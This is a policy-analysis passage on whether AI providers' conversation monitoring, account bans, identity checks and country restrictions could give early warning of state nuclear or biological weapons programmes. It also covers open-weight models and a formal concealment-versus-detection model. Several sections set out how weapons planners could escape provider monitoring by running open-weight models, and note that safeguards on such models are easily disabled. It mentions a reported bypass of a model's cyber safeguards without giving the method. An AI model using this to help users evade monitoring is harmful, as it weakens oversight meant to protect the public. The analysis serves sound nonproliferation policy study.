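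In a review, employees read a user's conversation, which can lead to a ban. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in all five of its published biology cases without claiming that the scientists meant harm. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the company suspected the researchers in each case of having links to the government or military of a restricted country, or of deliberately concealing who or where they were, so they were not banned merely for asking about viruses.

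OpenAI reserves referral, the most serious step, for imminent and credible threats, which an ordinary student's coursework should never resemble. Anthropic shared findings from its biology cases with authorities and other AI companies "where appropriate". Its public report does not name the scientists, which limits the harm to anyone wrongly suspected, unless the shared findings identified them.

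### Contesting a refusal

When OpenAI blocks an answer, the user can press the thumbs-down button, though the company has warned that this does not immediately lift checks on their account. Users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can write to support staff with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI tells organisations it turns down for GPT-Rosalind that they may be eligible later.

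OpenAI's Trusted Access terms allow the company to suspend or end an approved organisation's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, and they set out no appeal. A company may reasonably want this power to avoid helping to cause an epidemic, but a laboratory that loses access in the middle of a project has an equally good reason to want a hearing within days.

Users can appeal against losing a whole account, but the appeal may fail. In *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a user recounts losing access after one question and then having an appeal denied. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user describes applying as an individual to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, passing the identity check and still being refused. The user says support had no way to escalate the case. These posts are one-sided, and satisfied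 users seldom post on such forums, so they don't show how common these problems are.

On its programme pages, OpenAI does not report how many organisations apply, how many it refuses, or how many suspensions it reverses. The closest published figures are from Anthropic, which reversed about a tenth of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, but these cover every kind of violation. To judge how fairly a weapons classifier treats specialists, an outsider would need the number of flags and reversals in each field, preferably broken down by country. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account, which would help researchers in the EU if the act covers chatbots.

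### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

Foreign users can also lose access because of where they live. Anthropic's terms bar use from a small group of countries that includes China, Iran and Russia. OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, was open only to qualified business customers in the United States when it launched in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened it to other countries in June, Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports. When OpenAI verifies the identity of people who use its models through the API, it accepts only government documents from supported countries and territories.

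For nuclear work, such differences bear on the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It also commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for those purposes.

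Developing countries have complained for decades that controls on nuclear exports undercut their right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporting states reply that Article IV makes this right conditional on obeying the treaty's ban on spreading and acquiring weapons. Restrictions on AI models could revive this dispute. A model that can check a safety calculation or explain a foreign regulation is most useful to a country with few specialists, and American companies own most of the leading hosted models.

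This is weak as a legal claim but stronger as a political one. The treaty binds states, so a private company does not breach it by refusing a student in Jordan, and "fullest possible" leaves governments wide discretion. Politically, the IAEA relies on states to accept the Additional Protocol voluntarily and on exporters' governments to pass on what their suppliers notice. If AI monitoring looks like one more way for rich countries to ration nuclear knowledge, governments may become less willing to do either.

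Providers do have some reason to consider location. Iraq, Iran and Syria all hid nuclear facilities from inspectors, and a question about enrichment from a country under investigation may mean more than the same question from a country with nothing to explain. The difficulty is how little this reveals about any individual. Suppose concerning conversations are ten times as common in one country as elsewhere, at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. With a detection rate of 94.8% and the invented false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of that country's flags that are true would be

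$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.948}{0.00001 \times 0.948 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.009$$

That is about 1 correct flag in 106, which is ten times better than in the original example but still leaves 105 mistakes. On these numbers, location could help a reviewer decide which flags to read first. It would be a poor reason to refuse service to a whole country, because 99,999 of every 100,000 blocked conversations would have been harmless.

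### The American order of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The order covered Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected users. It arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

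A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department issued the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

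The government acted because it believed someone had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, not because of any concern about nuclear weapons. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the report. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without it.

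Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, Americans included, to be sure of complying. It did not try to separate its customers by nationality, probably because an email address and a payment card don't reveal it. The company's other models kept working. On 26 June the department allowed some approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company also promised to draw up security procedures with officials for its later models.

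The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and a foreign engineer could have used an older Claude model throughout. But it showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model from the rest of the world without notice or a detailed public explanation. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making this standard practice.

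A government with this power could quickly stop a weapons project's staff from using the model once it learned of the project. But a ban on all foreigners would also end the records that might have revealed the next project, and it would give foreign laboratories a reason to move to downloadable models that nobody can switch off. A provider that expected more orders of this kind would want to know every customer's nationality in advance.

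### What identity checks would change

Authorities can act on a warning much more easily if the provider has verified the user's identity. If the provider knows only that an alarming account belongs to a customer of another software company, authorities don't know whom to investigate. Verification also helps innocent users. For example, a reviewer who can see that an account belongs to a hospital's isotope department has a ready explanation for questions about irradiated uranium.

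An affiliation does not prove good intent. A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment industry, and he took designs with him to Pakistan. A check of his employer and qualifications would have cleared him. OpenAI's terms include controls on insiders that address this problem, but they depend on colleagues to notice and report misuse.

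The restrictions mainly burden people without suitable institutional backing. The virologist in Taiwan uses a personal account because the university has no institutional one. In the same discussion, a doctoral student in immunology in the United States reports being unable to use a personal account, paid for by the department, for half of the work. Another participant worries that the restrictions will widen the gap between well-funded centres and laboratories in Brazil and elsewhere.

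In November 2026, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for up to 200,000 researchers worldwide. This removes an obstacle for many of them, but most of the people complaining on the forum already had paid accounts, so they may still get the same blocked answers with a free one.

The doctoral student suggests checking individuals yearly, using academic transcripts, grant numbers and publications. A similar check seems feasible, because OpenAI already approves individuals for its cybersecurity programme. For nuclear work, a provider could also accept a letter from a regulator, or proof of a fellowship from the IAEA, which trains specialists from developing countries. A hedging state's regulator might vouch for people it shouldn't, so approved users would still need some monitoring.

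Providers that required identity checks would also end anonymous use of their models. A worker at a nuclear plant may want to find out whether a fault is dangerous before deciding to report it, and a journalist may not want a government to learn which laboratory a story concerns. Storing identity documents also creates a risk that they will be exposed. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs.

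A provider could get much of the benefit without checking every user's identity. It could leave textbook physics and biology open to anonymous users and require proof of identity only for the detailed dual-use answers it now gives through its trusted programmes. It would then know who received the most sensitive help, while a student with 500 questions about reactors could still ask most of them anonymously. But it would not identify planners who asked only ordinary questions, and they might be most of the staff in a state weapons programme.

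## Open-weight models and the requests no provider sees

Identity checks, classifiers and bans affect only people who use the provider's servers. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model leaves the developer no record, so even excellent monitoring can't produce a warning from those requests. The best downloadable models are now roughly four to seven months behind the best hosted ones, so a weapons project that lasts years would not have to wait long for a downloadable model that matches today's best hosted ones.

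### Who can see a request to a downloaded model

An open-weight model comes as files of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. The user loads them into a program that runs the model, without needing any contact with the developer. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, lists this privacy among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But it also explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them to every user once the weights are public. The developer can't withdraw the model either, because people keep copies and pass them on.

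The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI downloaded the weights from the website Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud-based servers and never used Z.ai's service. The tests included malicious hacking requests and sensitive questions about biology, and Z.ai would have received none of them.

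Other companies may still see something, depending on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the developer sees | What the company supplying the service or hardware sees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Requests, answers and account details | Often the developer itself |
| Another company's service | Nothing | Requests and answers as it processes them, and stored copies if it keeps any |
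| A rented machine | Nothing | The customer, the payment, the type of machine, the hours of use and the volume of traffic, but usually not the requests |
| The user's own machine | Nothing | The sale of the hardware |

A company that hosts open-weight models could monitor requests just as OpenAI or Anthropic can, but it can choose not to, and some hosts promise to keep no data. *How far behind are open models* describes testers who send confidential questions to such hosts under zero-retention agreements.

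Renting out a bare machine is different, because the customer installs the model and the cloud company supplies only processors and power. The company could in principle inspect its own hardware, but business customers would be unlikely to accept routine inspections. Its billing records don't state the purpose of a rental, and many ordinary firms rent powerful processors for weeks at a time, so the records would be unlikely to prompt an investigation. They might help an existing investigation by revealing that a suspect institute had been running a large model and where its files were.

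Downloads are also a weak clue to weapons proliferation. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions on consumer hardware, without the monitoring that a cloud service allows.

### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index, and treated the older leader as not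 significantly better if the open model beat it in at least 5% of the samples.

That test is lenient. If an open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. The gap in ability was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's estimate, published in July 2026, covers only cyber skills. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

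Later results are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had earlier beaten GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test of offensive hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. The tests differ too much to show that the gap is growing again.

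The real gap may be larger than four months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, which would turn four months into seven or eight. CAISI also found a wider gap on a private test than on a public one. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%.

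None of these figures measures skill at making weapons, so an open model could be years behind in weapons-relevant work or not behind at all. Epoch AI's index averages over general abilities, and AISI warns that its cyber results can't be used to infer other capabilities. CAISI asked models about sensitive biology, but it measured how often they complied and how much detail they gave, not whether their answers were right. Most of the information needed to check answers about nuclear weapons is classified.

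The gap may hardly matter for much of what a state programme would ask. An assistant half a year out of date can still draft a good request for quotes, which is what the Moscow procurement manager wanted from Claude.

### The planners that monitoring would lose

If weapons planners know that providers search conversations and report what they find, the careful ones have a reason to avoid hosted models. They can run an open-weight model themselves, and a state can also build its own. The remaining users would be those who don't know about the monitoring, don't care about it or can't manage without the hosted model. This displacement argument is the most serious objection to treating providers' records as an early warning of state programmes because, if it is right, the planners who leave are also those most likely to finish a weapon.

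An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 100 planners would use a hosted model if nobody monitored it. Sixty are careless and have a 1% chance each of producing a weapon, while 40 are careful and have a 10% chance each. If nobody stopped them, they would produce 4.6 weapons on average. Now suppose that publicity about monitoring drives away 30 of the careful planners. The provider can still observe the other 70, but they would produce only 1.6 of those 4.6 weapons, about a third, so a count of planners caught would miss most of the loss.

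Hosted models are better than open-weight ones, so avoiding them can slow a weapons project. The measured lag between the two puts a rough limit on the delay. If an open model could answer every question about half a year after a hosted one could, the project would lose half a year at most, and less if it was waiting for centrifuges anyway. A patient government could easily accept that delay. It would matter more to a small group in a hurry, especially one that needed the newest model to make up for its lack of experts.

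Hosted models are also easier to use, since a browser and a payment card are enough. Running the largest open models takes expensive processors and someone who can set them up. Cost does little to deter a state, though. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. Small groups have cheaper options too. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

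A better reply to the displacement argument is that organisations are not as careful as their most careful members. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. A weapons laboratory would enforce its rules more strictly than a typical company. But suppose a programme has 200 staff, each with a 1% chance of using a forbidden hosted model at some point during the project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

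$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Such a slip would produce a warning only if the provider recognised it, and someone who breaks the rules to tidy up a customs form reveals very little.

The strongest evidence that weapons developers have not all moved to open-weight models is Anthropic's list of conventional-weapons cases from 2026, described earlier. Three were in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude and local companies make some of the best open-weight models. Those developers had strong reasons to use a local model but chose Claude. Anthropic could see only the developers who used Claude, so the cases show that some serious developers still use hosted models, but not what share do. Building rockets is also less secret than building a nuclear weapon, and a nuclear programme would probably have stricter rules about foreign software.

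The shift of users to open-weight models matters less in biology, where even a careless individual may be dangerous. Such a person may never have thought about who reads the conversations, and so may still use a hosted model.

### Whether restricting open models would help

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models to keep planners from escaping monitoring could make matters worse. Most countries don't have the computing power to train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few ways to have AI that a foreign company doesn't control. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware and providers in countries with less oversight. Authorities would then see less than before, and the danger might not fall by as much.

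His evidence supports claims about demand for AI better than claims about dangerous uses of it. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and the Gartner survey. Both are good evidence that people get round restrictions on technology they want, but neither concerns weapons planners. The employees in the survey were also moving towards public AI tools, where a provider could see their requests.

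Gomes's paper does not answer the argument that if developers stopped releasing their best weights, the open models already in circulation would gradually become outdated, and planners who avoided hosted models would give up more capability each year. Stopping these releases would require China's cooperation, since Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all release leading open-weight models. Gomes is probably right that one country acting alone could achieve little. The United States has not tried so far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risks but apparently does not yet cover open ones.

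Gomes proposes putting the safeguards in the chips instead. He suggests three initial rules for new hardware:

- Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- The hardware would report periodically that it was complying, and would lose some of its capability if it failed to do so.

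An international body with a role similar to the IAEA's would oversee the system. He acknowledges that older chips would remain in use for years with little or no such control.

None of these rules records what people ask a model, which limits their use for early warning. A chip could certify that an institute had trained a large model, which might interest an analyst, but the institute's questions about enrichment would stay private. Gomes intends this, because he wants checks to reveal as little as possible about the work itself. His scheme might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would not restore the record that a provider loses when a user leaves.

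Lackner and Kara, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, conclude that responsibility will have to be shared but will fall "disproportionately" on the international nuclear security community. They argue that nuclear facilities are too varied and secretive for AI companies to anticipate every way of attacking one, that malicious users can easily disable the safeguards on open models, and that some developers may never include adequate safeguards. Operators and regulators should therefore assume that an attacker may have capable AI. Their recommendations include closer control of data, better protection against insiders and fake suppliers, and a review of how much information about facilities needs to be public.

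This is convincing for the threats they studied, theft of nuclear material and sabotage, because a guarded vault protects plutonium equally well whichever model the thief consulted. But the vault offers no protection when the government that owns it is building the weapon. The comparable safeguards against state programmes are inspectors, exporters and intelligence services, and whether they can keep up with improving technology is a separate question.

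### A model of concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog represent that contest mathematically. They give proliferators' ability to evade detection a score $P(t)$ and the world's ability to detect them a score $D(t)$, where $t$ is the number of years after 2025. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

$$\mathrm{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

The index starts at −30, because they set $P$ at 20 and $D$ at 50. After that, commercial technology, AI above all, pushes $P$ up along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

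$$P(t) = \frac{120}{1 + 5e^{-gt}}$$

Detection improves in jumps because governments and international agencies have tended to upgrade their methods only after a crisis. In the basic version, $D$ rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 points in year 7.

The paper's equation 5 converts the index into the probability that the outside world detects a secret programme. In the basic version it is

$$\Pr(D_t) = \pi_0 + \frac{1 - \pi_0}{1 + e^{0.4\,\mathrm{RAI}(t)}}, \qquad \pi_0 = 0.10$$

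The constant $\pi_0$ is the detection floor. It represents the chance that something gives a programme away however good concealment becomes. The curve is very steep. Detection is 89% likely when detectors are 5 points ahead, 55% likely when the two sides are level, and only 21% likely when detectors are 5 points behind. By 10 points behind it is down to 12%, barely above the floor. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make programmes easier to find as concealment improved. Equation 5 has the sign that the argument needs.)

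The model assumes that states attempt secret programmes at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.05 a year. This comes from giving each of about ten technically capable states a 0.5% annual chance of starting one. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is

$$R(10) = \int_0^{10} \lambda(t)\,[1 - \Pr(D_t)]\,dt$$

and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-R(10)}$.

Three scenarios differ in how fast concealment improves. At its underlying growth rate, concealment doubles every 36 months with "Limited AI", every 25 months with "Disruptive AI" and every seven months with "Transformative AI". Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot" programme that gives detectors three larger upgrades, starting in the first year, and makes them more sensitive to changes in the index. They also allow for opportunism, in which the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its starting level once concealment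 is far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, followed by the chance of at least one.

| Scenario | Ordinary detectors | Moonshot | Ordinary detectors, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
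| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Better detectors almost eliminate the risk when AI improves slowly and halve it in the middle scenario. In the fastest scenario, concealment still overtakes them within about a year and a half, so they barely reduce the risk unless opportunism is included. With opportunism, they cut the expected number of undetected attempts by more than a third, mainly by keeping the gap small enough to discourage some states from trying. Allison and Herzog conclude that, if AI advances that fast, governments would gain more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

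All the parameters are assumptions, and the two scores have no measurable unit. Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, so the 33% should not be read as the chance of a secret bomb. To check their assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year, they count the programmes discovered since 1991. Leaving out two that began before then gives a similar rate, about 0.06 a year. But this count excludes undiscovered programmes, which the model is meant to estimate.

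### Whether a higher floor halves the risk

Allison and Herzog do not apply their model to AI providers' records, but the records fit naturally into its detection floor, because a provider can notice a careless engineer however well the programme has hidden its buildings. In their discussion of limitations, they say that raising the floor from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the ten-year risk in the fast-AI scenarios and barely changes the baseline.

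Equation 5 does not support this. Subtracting the detection probability from 1 gives the share of attempts that go undetected:

$$1 - \Pr(D_t) = (1 - \pi_0)\,\frac{e^{0.4\,\mathrm{RAI}(t)}}{1 + e^{0.4\,\mathrm{RAI}(t)}}$$

When concealment is far ahead, the fraction on the right is almost exactly 1, so the undetected share falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. The floor appears nowhere else in the calculation. Even with opportunism, the rate of attempts depends on the index and not on the floor. The ten-year total is therefore proportional to $1 - \pi_0$ in every scenario, and the higher floor multiplies it by

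$$\frac{0.85}{0.90} \approx 0.944$$

That is a fall of about 5.6%, the same proportion in the slow scenario as in the fast one.

The published result for Transformative AI can be checked by hand. Concealment overtakes detection after about 1.07 years, and for the remaining 8.93 years the chance of detecting an attempt is nearly always at its floor. With a floor of 0.10, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.05 × 0.90 × 8.93 ≈ 0.40, which matches the paper. With a floor of 0.15, it is 0.05 × 0.85 × 8.93 ≈ 0.38. The same proportional reduction would lower the total including opportunism from 1.44 to 1.36. Halving the risk would require a floor of 0.55.

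The paper's appendix reports that lowering the floor from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the risk by approximately 25%, which is close to the increase of about 27% that the equation gives (0.95 ÷ 0.75). The main text repeats the appendix's figure shortly after the claim about halving, so the paper contradicts itself, and the halving appears to be a mistake. The appendix also ranks the floor as one of the two strongest influences on the risk, although it reports larger effects, of roughly 40%, for the ceiling on concealment and for the threshold at which opportunism begins. Governments can still do more about the floor than about a technological ceiling, which is a reason to raise the floor.

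Now suppose that provider monitoring catches a share $m$ of the programmes that everyone else would miss. If this chance is independent of the others, the new floor is

$$\pi_0' = 1 - (1 - \pi_0)(1 - m)$$

and the ten-year risk falls by exactly the share $m$. The invented chain of conditions at the beginning gave a 6% chance of a useful warning. That would raise the floor from 0.10 to about 0.154, nearly the change that the paper discusses. For a state programme with only a 5% chance of using a hosted model, the chain gave 0.6%, which would raise the floor to about 0.105. In the Transformative AI scenario without opportunism, the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.403 to 0.379 in the first case and to 0.401 in the second.

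Even the larger reduction is small, but in that scenario it is more than the moonshot achieves, since better detectors reduce the figure only to 0.388. When concealment clearly outperforms detection, only small, independent chances of discovery remain, and a provider's records could be one of them. In the middle scenario, however, the moonshot halves the risk, while monitoring would remove at most 6% of it.

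This use of the model undervalues monitoring in one respect, because the equation accounts for whether the outside world discovers a programme but not when. A warning during the design stage counts the same as a satellite picture of a finished plant, although the warning leaves far more time for diplomacy.

The model also overstates monitoring's value by holding the floor constant for ten years. The AI progress that increases concealment in the model would also improve the open-weight models that let planners avoid providers. If the chance that a programme uses a hosted model fell from 50% to 5% over the decade as a result, monitoring's contribution would shrink from 6% to 0.6%, and most of that loss could come in the years when few other ways of detecting the programme remained.
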